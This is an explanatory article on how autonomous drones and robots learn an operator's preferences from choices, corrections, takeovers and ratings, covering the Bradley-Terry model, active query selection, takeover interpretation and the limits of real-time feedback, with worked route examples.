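# Learning operator preferences for autonomous systems in human-autonomy teams

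## What does it mean for a machine to learn its operator's preferences?

In preference learning, an autonomous system such as a drone, robot or car estimates how its operator would like a job done and adjusts its behaviour to match. It learns from the operator's answers to questions, ratings of its behaviour, corrections, or decisions to take over the controls. Preference learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning that also draws on human factors, the study of how people work with equipment.

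Suppose an operator is supervising an autonomous drone as it searches a wooded valley for a missing hiker. Flying low and fast lets the drone cover more ground before dark but makes it more likely to hit a branch. If it flies higher and slower, it will probably survive but may not reach the hiker in time. The operator also has to check the drone's images and decide whether a patch of orange is a jacket or a scrap of tarpaulin. This leaves them little attention for deciding how much risk the drone should take to search faster, though someone has to decide.

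The drone and its operator form a human-autonomy team, which is one or more people and one or more autonomous machines that depend on each other to complete a shared task. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies expert committee's review written with military operations in mind, uses much the same definition for teams of people and AI systems. The operator is the person who directs, supervises or works beside the machine during the task. The drone's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes, for example "slow down when the camera picks up branches within five metres". A reward function is a formula that scores the machine's behaviour, giving higher scores to behaviour that is better by someone's standard. A preference is the operator's ranking of acceptable ways to do the job.

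Suppose a drone can fly route A, which covers 12 hectares in ten minutes with a 2% chance of a crash, or route B, which covers 8 hectares with a 0.5% chance. Let the score be the hectares covered minus *w* times the percentage chance of a crash. Route A then scores 12 − 2*w* and route B scores 8 − 0.5*w*, so A scores higher whenever *w* is below about 2.7. The weight *w* represents the operator's preference as the number of hectares they would give up to reduce the chance of a crash by one percentage point. If an operator carefully chooses A, we can infer that their *w* is below about 2.7. Reward learning, which means estimating a reward function from what people do, choose or say, relies on inferences of this kind.

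How much the machine has to learn depends on its autonomy level, the amount of control or authority people grant it for a given function. The level can differ between functions, so the drone might hold its altitude without asking, propose the next stretch of search, and wait for permission before it descends below the treetops. Carmakers use a single scale of six levels, from fully manual driving to full automation. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes Level 3 as the level at which the car mostly drives itself but the driver must be able to take back control within about ten seconds. The National Academies add a related scale for how specific the operator's inputs must be. It runs from manual control, through programming each parameter and picking from a "playbook" of preset behaviours, to giving the machine only a goal. Instructions further along that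 scale leave more choices open, and the operator's preferences matter for those choices.

### Preferences, orders, goals, rules and skills

Much of what an operator communicates is not preference at all.

| Kind | Example from the search | What the drone should do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference | The operator would accept a slightly higher crash risk to finish the valley before dark | Estimate it, and use it to choose between acceptable routes |
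| Order | "Go and look at the north bank now" | Carry it out, this once |
| Mission goal | Find the hiker alive | Judge every route by whether it helps |
| Safety rule | Stay at least 100 metres from the rescue helicopter | Obey it whatever the gain in speed |
| Skill | Holding steady in gusty wind | Get better at it, by practice or engineering |

All of these can reach the drone as the same signal. Suppose the operator takes the controls and pulls the drone up. The low pass may have looked too risky, the helicopter may have been approaching, the operator may have wanted a look at the ridge, or the drone may have been wobbling in the wind and the operator no longer trusted it to hold its course. Only a dislike of the risk is a reason to raise *w*. A machine that treats every takeover as a preference will fly more cautiously even when the operator stepped in because of its poor flying or a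 passing helicopter.

Designers need to take the most care in separating preferences from safety rules. If they enter the helicopter distance as one more weighted term in the score, enough extra hectares will outweigh a breach. Safety rules therefore have to be fixed limits, kept separate from the score.

Most goals also come from someone other than the operator. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, argue that a human-autonomy team takes its broad objectives from its organisation, so the machine should reason about the more immediate goals within them. For example, the rescue service decides that the hiker comes first, and the operator decides how to fly that afternoon.

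### Why designers do not write the formula themselves

It is hard for a designer to set *w* to a fixed value, such as 2, because nobody knows the right number. Even the operator, who can easily say "be a bit careful", would struggle to give an exchange rate between hectares and percentage points. The right number also depends on the situation. It should fall as daylight runs out and rise if there is no spare drone. The designer has to think of each such dependence months before the search and add a term for it to the formula. Forgetting a term does damage, since a drone scored only on ground covered and crashes avoided has no reason to slow down for a usable photograph.

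Lyons and colleagues link the need for human-autonomy teams to these open-ended missions, in which planners cannot specify every parameter beforehand. Bainbridge (1983) had already observed in *Ironies of Automation* that written procedures in industrial plants cannot cover every possibility, so plants keep an operator to fill in the gaps.

The simpler remedy is a switch with a few fixed settings, say "cautious", "normal" and "fast", and this is the right choice for a lot of work. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that pre-programmed automation does well on simple, repeatable, low-risk tasks, and that people trust it largely because they can predict it. Fixed settings fall short when the best choice depends on something that changes during the task, such as the drone operator's backlog. Extra speed only lengthens the queue when 200 images are already waiting to be checked, but it may be worth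 a good deal of risk when the queue is empty. The operator would have to remember to move the switch as the backlog changes, and is most likely to forget when the images are piling up.

People also differ, and Rauffet notes that a mismatch between a driver's style and the car's can cause discomfort as well as danger. None of this proves that a learned weight is better than a sensible default. A learned weight can be wrong, and it is harder to test than a three-position switch.

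### An operator is not a paid annotator

The best-known use of reward learning is in training chatbots. Companies pay annotators to compare pairs of answers, fit a reward function to the comparisons, and train the chatbot to score well on it. A drone might use a similar method, but under very different conditions.

A chatbot company can collect comparisons from many people and average out their mistakes. The drone has only one operator, or two or three over a long shift, and must learn from the evidence they give in an afternoon. Averaging over strangers would help only as a starting point, since the aim is to suit this operator. An annotator can also take another minute over a hard comparison without causing any trouble, whereas the drone's operator is already running a search, and a question about altitude takes attention away from what is on the screen. The drone's mistakes also have physical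 consequences. If it tries a low pass to find out whether the operator minds, it may hit a tree, while a bad answer from a half-trained chatbot can simply be discarded.

A less obvious difference is that the machine's learning changes the operator's job. As a drone gets better at flying, its operator stops flying and monitors it instead. Bainbridge points out that manual skills decay without use, so a once-expert operator may perform like a beginner when taking over after months of monitoring. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. This implies that a machine that learns from takeovers can get worse examples as it improves. Computer aid can also add work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which it made overall performance worse, because operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

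People adapt to the machine, too. The National Academies describe an experiment in which a software agent served as one of three crew members controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent could exchange messages in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what its human crewmates needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed the work on each target. The humans then adopted the agent's way of working, and coordination broke down across the whole crew. A preference learner trained on their later behavior would have learned, in part, habits they had picked up from the agent.

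### From supervisory control to human-autonomy teaming

The drone operator's job is a form of what engineers in the 1970s called "supervisory control", in which automation controls a system from moment to moment while a person sets the goals, watches for trouble, diagnoses it and steps in. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed this kind of control for remotely operated undersea vehicles, including their use in underwater search.

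Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic criticism five years later. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not automate. One of these is monitoring, which people do badly. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which little happens. The operator also cannot verify in real time that a fast computer is following its rules. In her view, the operator can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions are acceptable.

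That judgement is very close to the one an operator makes in preference learning. Bainbridge thought it hopeless to ask people for such a judgement in a plant that had brought in the computer precisely because human judgement was not good enough. The human is in a better position when the question is one of preference, because an operator who is a poor judge of whether the flight controller is working properly may still have the authority to say how much risk the search is worth.

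Rauffet describes how airliner cockpit crews shrank from five people in the 1950s to two today, who mostly plan, supervise and make decisions. By the mid-1990s, researchers were writing about AI as a teammate for human operators. The newer term, human-autonomy teaming, distinguishes autonomy from automation. Lyons and colleagues describe automation as doing a narrow, preprogrammed job, while autonomy can adapt to situations its designers did not foresee and has some authority to direct its own actions. Their example is a pilot who readily relies on an autopilot but would balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone instead of a trusted wingman. The field had grown large enough for Schelble, Barron and colleagues (2020) to find 76 articles that met the criteria for *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, their review of its experiments. The division of labour has stayed conservative. *AI-Driven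 Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) describes a military version in which people keep responsibility for the mission and the high-level decisions, and machines perform the tasks people assign them.

### Should anyone call it a teammate?

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks machines should not be called teammates. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his 2021 book *Human-Centered AI*, he prefers "tele-bot" or "supertool", and he counts drones as tele-bots even when they hover, follow waypoints and return to base on their own. He objects mainly because computers are not legally or morally liable for anything, and he points out that the US Air Force changed its terminology to "remotely piloted" vehicles to make clear who is. He also thinks the teammate metaphor produces bad designs. One team building a rescue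 robot had it describe its video to the operators in text messages, although the video itself would have given them more detail faster, as it would for operators checking a drone's images.

The National Academies committee granted that Shneiderman's argument had merit but kept the word "teammate". Soldiers already work in teams with animals, so a teammate need not be human. A sufficiently autonomous machine can be a teammate because, unlike a rifle or a map, it can carry out a part of the task that others depend on. The committee denied that being a teammate implies equal authority or any loss of human control. It also conceded that the AI systems of the time fell well short of what an effective teammate needs, but argued that the standard was worth building towards.

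The two sides differ less than their vocabulary suggests, since both keep a human in charge and warn against presenting machines as people. An experiment by Nass, Fogg and Moon, in *Can computers be teammates?*, indicates that what the machine is called may matter less than how the work is arranged. People who were told they were interdependent with a computer came to see it as part of their team, rated its information more highly and conformed to it more. Giving people a shared team identity with the computer had no such effect. The conformity is the worrying part for reward learning, because an operator who goes along with the drone will give feedback that confirms whatever the drone already does.

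A more practical complaint is that the word "team" covers too much. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 studies from 53 papers on human-AI teams. In the largest group, 18 studies, one AI assisted one person who made the final decision, often on a task such as identifying a dog's breed from a photograph. Only seven of the papers concerned aviation, the military or space. Findings about "human-AI teams" may therefore have little relevance to operating a drone. Bruni et al., who build such systems, call the tool-or-teammate debate "quite sterile" and propose the term "sidekick" instead.

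Learning does put some strain on the tool view. Shneiderman's supertools include microscopes, telescopes and bulldozers, which work the same way from day to day. A drone that spends a week adapting to one operator's risk tolerance changes its behavior, and the operator on the next shift has to learn how it now behaves. Shneiderman's point about responsibility still holds and, if anything, matters more. The drone cannot be held responsible for a crash, and the weight that made it fly low came from an operator who may never have known they were setting it.

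## How are choices, corrections and takeovers turned into a reward function?

Software infers a drone's weights from an operator's ordinary acts, such as picking a route or grabbing the controls, so the operator can set them without knowing it. The inference needs a model of how people choose. If people always picked the option they preferred, one choice would rule out every weight inconsistent with it. In the earlier example, a careful choice of the faster route put *w* below 2.7 in this way. Real operators misread maps and get distracted, so the usual models assume only that people are more likely to pick the option they prefer.

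### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard model goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things by comparing them in pairs. In this model, the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two options by the person's own standard, and e is about 2.718. If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. When β is 1, an option whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is three points higher has a 95% chance.

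The rationality parameter β represents how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to never making a mistake. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the formula as the one that adds no further assumptions about a person when all we know is how far, on average, their choices fall short of the best one available.

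Suppose two routes differ in time and risk, and the reward for each is −*w_t* × time − *w_r* × risk. Route A has a time of 1.0 and a risk of 3, and Route B has a time of 1.4 and a risk of 1. The drone's operator is either hasty (*w_t* = 5, *w_r* = 0.5) or cautious (*w_t* = 2.5, *w_r* = 1).

| | Hasty operator | Cautious operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward of route A | −5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 3 = −6.5 | −2.5 × 1.0 − 1 × 3 = −5.5 |
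| Reward of route B | −5 × 1.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −7.5 | −2.5 × 1.4 − 1 × 1 = −4.5 |
| Chance of choosing B (β = 1) | 27% | 73% |

The drone starts with a prior, its assumption about the operator's preferences before it observes any behavior. Suppose the prior gives "hasty" and "cautious" equal probability. When the operator chooses B, the drone applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the probability of each type by the chance that this type would choose B, then rescaling so the two add up to 1. The probability of "cautious" becomes 0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73. Every further choice of B multiplies the odds of "cautious" by about 2.7, so a second choice brings the probability to 0.88 and a third to 0.95. A choice of A would cancel one choice of B.

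These figures depend heavily on β and on the prior. If β were 0.2, three choices of B would raise "cautious" only to 0.65, and if it were 3, a single choice would raise it to 0.95. A designer who overestimates the operator's consistency therefore gets a drone that settles on an answer too soon. If the prior had given "hasty" a 90% chance, three choices of B would raise "cautious" only to 0.69. Doubling both weights and halving β leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so no number of comparisons can distinguish an operator with strong preferences from one who chooses consistently.

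Real operators vary more than two types can capture. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) score behaviour with a weighted sum of features, like the one above, and represent what the machine has learned so far with a sample of many possible sets of weights. This works well when there are only a few weights.

### Fitting a neural reward model

A weighted sum cannot represent every preference. For example, an operator might not mind risk until it passes some threshold. Designers can instead use a neural network as the reward function and train it on the operator's choices. Training gradually adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the average loss. For one comparison, the loss is −log P(the choice the operator made), where P comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the operator chose B. If the network scores the routes as the hasty operator would, it gives B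 a 27% chance, and the loss is 1.31. If it scores them as the cautious operator would, the loss is 0.31.

This can go wrong with little data. If the operator has made only three choices and picked B each time, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, so the network can end up with enormous rewards. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty for large rewards and for rewards that jump from one moment to the next. They also point out that comparisons of whole clips do not determine a unique reward for each moment. The operator has only said which flight was better, and the network has to divide the credit among that flight's moments.

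A network trained this way also gives a single estimate, with no measure of its uncertainty. Bıyık's Stanford thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), instead uses Gaussian processes, which can represent nonlinear reward functions and track uncertainty, but the computation is practical only for a small number of features.

### What each signal assumes about the person

Operators do much more than answer questions about pairs of routes, and Jeon and colleagues treat all operator behaviour as choices, even when nobody listed the options. To learn from a signal, the designer has to specify which options the person was choosing from and what each would have meant for the machine's behaviour. The Bradley-Terry formula then extends to any number of options. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the machine cannot observe an unlisted set of options, and that a wrong guess about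 it leads to wrong conclusions about the reward.

In a demonstration, the operator flies the route by hand. The software treats this flight as a choice from all the flights the operator could have made, so one demonstration can rule out many more weights than one comparison. This assumes that the operator was able to fly any of those routes and picked nearly the best. If the operator flies slowly because the control sticks are too sensitive, the drone will learn to fly slowly. Bıyık's thesis lists several reasons to doubt the assumption. Machines with many joints are hard to steer by hand, and people can be consistently too cautious or too bold when outcomes are uncertain. The thesis also cites research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

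Physical and steering corrections are smaller interventions, such as pushing a robot arm aside or nudging a drone away from a branch. It is hard to tell how much of the path the person meant to change. One method bends the whole planned path smoothly through the corrected point, keeping its start and end fixed. It then assumes the person preferred the resulting path to all those that other nudges would have produced. This requires them to have pushed by the right amount, but an operator who moved the drone two metres from a branch may have wanted five. A weaker assumption is that the person preferred the new path to the old one, which makes the correction another comparison. Jeon and colleagues note that such a correction also gives no information about where the person wants the machine to go, because the end of the path stays fixed.

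A takeover is harder to interpret. Jeon and colleagues start with the simplest case, in which a person switches a robot off. The person had two options, to switch it off or to do nothing, and chose a future in which the robot stays where it is over one in which it carries on as planned. That assumes the person knew what the robot was about to do. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes a fuller model named MILE, which separates what the person wants from what they expect the robot to do. It also gives stepping in a cost, such as physical or mental effort. In simplified form:

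P(takeover) = Φ(value of the operator's own action − value of the action they expect from the machine − cost)

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, so that zero gives 50%.

With MILE, the software can also learn from the absence of a takeover. If the operator is present and able to step in but does not, the machine's behaviour was probably acceptable. The strength of this evidence depends on the operator's cost of taking over. Suppose the operator's own action would have been either two points better than the drone's or no better. An attentive operator with a cost of 1 would take over 84% of the time in the first case and 16% in the second, so a moment without a takeover multiplies the odds of "no better" by about 5. For an operator busy with many images, with a cost of 3, the chances fall to 16% and 0.1%, and a moment without a takeover multiplies the odds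 by only 1.2, which is very weak evidence of approval. If the software assumes a cost of 1 for the busy operator, it will soon become too confident that the operator approves.

Scalar feedback is a running numerical rating of the machine's behaviour, given while it acts. Two well-known methods interpret it differently. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, treats the rating as a reward and favours the actions it predicts will be rated highest. COACH, from MacGlashan and colleagues in 2017, treats it as an advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the machine usually does in that situation. For example, the cautious operator's drone has always flown route A, and the operator is pleased when it first tries B and gives it +1. A week later the drone flies B every time, and the operator, who now expects this, gives 0. A drone using TAMER would then predict lower ratings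 for B and might drift back to A, while one using COACH would have no reason to change, because 0 means that B is as good as its usual behaviour.

Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated a robot relative to their expectations, which favours the second reading. But an advantage depends on the machine's behaviour at the time, so old ratings go out of date as the machine improves. Ratings can also fall because of feedback drift, a change over time in the standard by which a person judges the same behaviour.

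Annotators can also give reasons for their choices. Nayak and colleagues, from Clemson University and a US Army ground vehicle centre, collected 350 comparisons of simulated off-road drives. For each comparison, the annotator also ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and the network learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. This method assumes that people know why they prefer something and that the list includes their reason. The team then trained robots on the task reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three annotators compared drives without knowing which version had produced each one.

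| What the reward model was trained with | Drives that reached the goal safely (0.1 / 0.2) | Comparisons won with annotators (0.1 / 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choices only | 66.7% / 65.0% | 33.1% / 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% / 68.3% | 65.4% / 66.6% |
| Choices and the penalty on rewards | 75.0% / 81.7% | 68.3% / 81.8% |
| Choices, reasons and the penalty | 78.3% / 73.3% | 67.2% / 80.0% |

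Adding reasons helped a good deal compared with using choices alone. But the penalty, which needs no input from the operator, helped at least as much in all four comparisons, and adding reasons to it improved only one of the four figures. Designers should therefore try the penalty before asking operators for reasons.

Plain language can convey more than a tick-box, but taking it literally causes problems. A drone can obey "Do not go over the water" by never leaving the ground. Jeon and colleagues avoid this by treating the sentence as a choice from the sentences the person could have used. Someone who wanted the drone to stay put would have said so, which makes that reading unlikely. The method assumes that people choose their words with the alternatives in mind, and it still needs software that can work out which flights fit a sentence. Bıyık reports that one method of learning from spoken-style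 comments was almost twice as fast in elapsed time as learning from comparisons, because the person only had to watch one behaviour instead of two. The person's choice of which aspect to comment on was also informative.

### Combining the signals

For each set of weights, the software can calculate the probability of what the person did in each signal and multiply these probabilities together. Each signal can have its own β, so a careful comparison can count for more than a hurried correction. Multiplying assumes that, once the weights are known, one action gives no further information about the next. This is doubtful when an operator is in a bad mood, since ten irritable takeovers in an hour are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

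The operator's choice of signal is also informative. Shutting the drone down instead of nudging it or telling it to climb suggests that the problem was serious. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between signals "meta-choice".

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık and five colleagues, 2020) combines demonstrations with preference queries, which show a person two or more behaviours and ask which is better. The demonstrations provide an initial estimate of the reward function, and the queries refine it. Bıyık's thesis explains that demonstrations give broad but noisy information, while a comparison can isolate a single point they left unclear. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, software that picked whichever type of feedback would be most informative also chose demonstrations early on and comparisons later. For the drone, the operator might fly one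 practice route by hand and then answer a few questions about how close to the trees is too close.

### Choosing which question to ask

Each comparison carries little information, so the choice of comparisons matters. In active query selection, the software looks for the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. Splitting the remaining possibilities in half is a natural approach, but it can produce questions people can't answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that needs to learn how fast to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. The halving question is whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1, and nobody can tell those speeds apart. They also prove that under "volume removal", a popular method of this kind, a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score. The method had worked in practice only because the search for the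 best question tended to get stuck on a different one.

Their alternative is to maximise information gain, which has two parts:

information gain = uncertainty about what the person will answer − uncertainty the person's answer would still have if the machine knew their weights

The second part is large when the person would choose almost at random, so subtracting it filters out questions that are hard to answer. For example, if the hasty and cautious types are equally likely, the drone cannot predict whether the operator will choose route A or B, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. But even an operator of known type picks the less suitable route 27% of the time, which accounts for 0.84 bits, so the question is worth only 0.16 bits. A choice between a route with time 1.0 and risk 7 and one with time 2.2 and risk 1 is more informative. The hasty operator prefers the first and the cautious operator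 the second, each by three points, so either would choose their preferred route 95% of the time. That question is worth 0.72 bits, and one answer shifts the drone's estimate of the operator's type as much as three answers about A and B.

Questions also become less informative as the machine learns. Once the probability of "cautious" has reached 0.95, asking about A and B again is expected to yield only 0.03 bits. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question, such as the time it takes to answer, and prove that the machine should stop asking when no remaining question would yield enough information to outweigh its penalty.

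Fifteen people tried the method in simulation and 12 tried it on a Fetch robot, a wheeled base with an arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by information gain and half by volume removal. People found the information-gain questions easier in every task, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. But the participants had nothing else to do while they answered, and the experimenters had asked them to rank the features beforehand so that their answers would be consistent. A drone operator has not ranked the features, and answering questions adds to the workload of the search.

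Two long flights that differ in speed, height and camera angle can be tiring to compare even when one is clearly better. The formula misses this difficulty because it treats a question as easy whenever one option has a much higher reward. As partial remedies, Bıyık and colleagues suggest adding an "About Equal" button, which reduced wrong answers in their simulations, and favouring pairs of options that differ mainly in one feature. Both remedies still depend on a model of the person, and Bıyık and colleagues name that model's accuracy as the method's main limitation.

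### Learning from overrides, step by step

With takeovers, the operator decides when to give feedback, so the system doesn't have to choose what to ask. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deployable Vision-driven UAV River Navigation via Human-in-the-loop Preference Alignment*, developed a method for a camera drone that follows a river. At each step the drone proposes a move, such as one metre forward or a 15-degree turn, and a human overseer either lets it proceed or substitutes another move. Each substitution is recorded as a preference for the overseer's move over the drone's in that situation. Because each comparison covers a single step, the method doesn't have to work out which moves made a whole flight better or worse.

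SPAR-H uses each comparison twice. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the drone's policy, which makes the overseer's move more likely in that situation. It also trains a reward model on the same comparisons and uses this model to improve the policy at steps where the overseer did not intervene, limiting how far one update can change the policy. Direct training gives precise corrections that generalize poorly to other situations, whereas the reward model generalizes better but can be wrong.

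The researchers collected five simulated flights totaling 846 steps, of which the overseer overrode 144, or 17%. The override rate ranged from 5% to 53% across flights. SPAR-H had the highest average score of the seven learning methods they compared, which included COACH and two methods that copy the overseer's moves. Its scores also varied least between starting points. Using only the direct route came second, and using only the reward model barely improved on the original policy. The scores came from the same five starting points as the training flights, so they are a weak test of how the drone would do elsewhere.

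The researchers then flew a real drone along 1.7 kilometres of the Wabash River in Indiana, using five batteries and taking 377 steps. They retrained the policy every ten steps if there had been any overrides. The overseer overrode 23% of steps overall, and fewer in the second half. On the first flight, an error in recognising water stalled the drone near a bridge. On the last, it passed a highway bridge without help despite the same kind of error. The flights are good evidence that a small number of overrides can change a real drone's behaviour within an afternoon. They are weaker evidence of how much the method contributed, because the researchers did not fly the drone over the same stretch without retraining the policy, and the later stretches may have been easier.

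It is also doubtful that the drone learned a preference. The overseer had instructions to step in only when a move was unsafe or clearly inefficient, and the simulated score counted newly covered stretches of river, so almost any competent overseer would have made similar corrections. In the terms of the search example, the drone was mostly acquiring a skill. The same mathematics would apply to an operator's preference for flying low or high, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

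### Learning from the seconds before a correction

SPAR-H learns from the moment of the override. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) asked whether the moments before a correction are useful too. They reused 876 corrections from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, 120 people supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects, and they could pause the arm to correct its path.

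The researchers turned each correction into two sets of comparisons. The first set, based on how the person corrected the arm, compares the corrected path with the arm's planned path at 30 points along the way. The researchers assumed the corrected path was better at every point. The second set is based on when the person stepped in. Here they assumed that the arm's behaviour looked slightly worse at each moment than at the moment before, until the person intervened. They also tried a version in which the behaviour first improves and then gets worse.

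Nobody can observe what a person values, so they tested the learned values indirectly, in two ways. The first test was to work out where the person wanted the arm to go, scored by the mismatch between the predicted and true target, where 0 is perfect. In the experiments for choosing a model, the "how" comparisons did best, with a mismatch of 0.07, against 0.16 for the "when" comparisons. Comparing whole paths instead of matching points gave 0.70. The second test was to predict how long it would be until the person stepped in. Here the "when" comparisons did best, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, against 1.18 for "how". A model combining the two did well on both tests, but was not significantly better than the stronger single source on either. It also worked about as well for people whose corrections it had never seen.

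A simple formula like the drone's can be the wrong form for a person's judgements. When the researchers replaced the neural network with a weighted sum of the same features, the mismatch for the "how" comparisons rose from 0.07 to 1.57. This is evidently an example of misspecification, in which the form of reward function the machine can represent does not fit what the person cares about.

The study supports the idea that timing carries information, but it has two limitations for drone designers. Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a robot on the learned values, so they do not know whether people would have needed to correct it less. All 876 cases also ended in a correction, so the model only had to predict when a person would step in, not whether they would. This matters because a drone will spend most of its time on flights where nobody steps in.

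### When a takeover misleads

These methods all treat a takeover as a judgement on what the machine was doing. Wang and Fitzgerald themselves note that people's decisions to intervene do not always match whether the robot was succeeding or failing. Even when neither a passing helicopter nor wobbly flying explains a takeover, the operator may have acted for reasons unrelated to how much risk they would accept.

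Operators may also take over because they are afraid. Bıyık notes that people stop robots when they anticipate an error as well as after one has happened. An operator who thinks the drone is about to hit a branch will pull it up, even if it would have cleared the branch by three metres and they would have been happy with that margin. The operator is mistaken about the drone's path, and raising *w_r* does not correct that mistake. MILE can account for such mistakes because it models what the person expects the machine to do. But it has to estimate both those expectations and the person's values from the same takeovers, and a handful of takeovers could fit either explanation.

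Operators may take over because they are bored with monitoring and want to fly, even when the drone is doing exactly what they want. A method that assumes the behaviour got steadily worse before every takeover would then assign too low a reward to the last seconds of a good flight.

The operator may also take over to check that the controls respond, perhaps before the drone enters a gorge. The takeover may also be an accident, as when a sleeve catches the stick.

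In the route example, suppose the drone sets off on route A three times, and each time the operator takes over and flies B. If these are ordinary choices, the probability of "cautious" rises to 0.95. Now suppose that half of the time, what the operator does has nothing to do with preference and is equally likely to produce A or B. Each takeover then multiplies the odds by 1.6 instead of 2.7, and three of them raise the probability of "cautious" to only 0.80. This kind of noise slows learning, but enough data will overcome it. Stray takeovers that all point the same way are a worse problem. A nervous operator nearly always pulls up, so every scare counts as evidence for "cautious", and more data only strengthens the wrong conclusion. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of the person, a robot can learn a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

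Using a lower β for takeovers than for deliberate comparisons is sensible, but it helps only with the noise. Dealing with the bias requires some evidence of the operator's motive. A slip usually lasts a moment, and after a test the operator tends to hand back control without changing the route, so a designer could exclude takeovers that fit those patterns. Fear is harder to recognise, because a frightened operator does what a cautious one would do. The drone should hand over control immediately whatever the motive, since a takeover is an order. The change to *w_r* can wait until after the flight, when the operator can say which takeovers were about risk.

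## How much feedback can an operator give in real time?

An operator in the middle of a search can give the drone much less feedback than one who answers questions after the flight.

A rough budget gives an idea of how much less. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the operator does nothing but answer preference queries, at ten seconds per comparison. Ten minutes then yield 60 answers. If each question splits the remaining possibilities evenly, a flawless answer is worth 1 bit. An operator who picks the wrong option 20% of the time gives

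1 − [0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8)] ≈ 0.28 bits

per answer, or about 17 bits in ten minutes. It takes 3 bits to place a weight in one of eight ranges, so 17 bits could at best fix five weights that coarsely. That is enough for a simple score like the drone's, but nowhere near enough to train a neural reward model from scratch.

Studies have usually used far more feedback than an operator could give in real time. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) notes that Christiano and colleagues needed over 5,500 comparisons per policy when they trained software to play Atari games in 2017. At ten seconds each, that is more than 15 hours of answering. Zhu and colleagues used between 800 and 2,200 comparisons for three simulated driving tasks, or roughly two to six hours of answering. They add that most preference research in robotics avoids this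 work by replacing the person with an oracle, a program that uses the true reward function to answer. An oracle never tires or makes a mistake, so the number of queries it needs to answer is a poor guide to what an operator would have to do.

### Ten minutes of continuous rating

People can give scalar feedback much faster, because they don't have to stop and compare two things. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a study from Duke University and the US Army Research Laboratory, collected this kind of feedback from 50 adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithm. Each participant watched software learn three simple video games: bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and chasing an opponent through a maze. They rated how well the software was playing by hovering a mouse over a window. The recordings contain about two ratings a second, or about 1,200 in ten minutes.

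The software added each rating to the game's own reward and learned from the total by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In the two mazes, ten minutes of ratings produced a success rate up to 30% higher than the same algorithm achieved without them. The software also matched that algorithm's performance in half the training time. In bowling, the ratings made little difference.

While the person was rating, GUIDE also trained a second neural network to predict their ratings from the image on the screen and the software's action. After ten minutes the person stopped, and this network supplied the ratings for another ten minutes.

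These are good results for untrained people, but the setting was favourable. The game's own reward already specified the goal of finding treasure, which any player would share. Like the overseer of the river drone, the raters were mostly helping a machine learn a skill. They also watched one game at a time, with breaks in between and no other tasks, conditions that no working operator has.

### Which moment was the rating about?

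Operators can only rate a drone's behaviour after it happens. If an operator takes 1.5 seconds to respond, a drone flying at 10 metres per second has travelled another 15 metres. A bad rating for passing too close to a pine may therefore arrive when the drone is over a clearing, and software that pairs each rating with the moment it arrives will learn to avoid clearings.

Even simple reactions take a noticeable time. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017) reports a lag of about 0.66 seconds when people were asked to tense their forearm whenever a simulated robot bent its arm. Forming a judgement presumably takes longer. TAMER accounts for the delay by spreading each rating over earlier moments, as Guangliang Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. The designer specifies the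 probability of each delay, and each past moment gets a share of the rating equal to the probability that the person was reacting to it.

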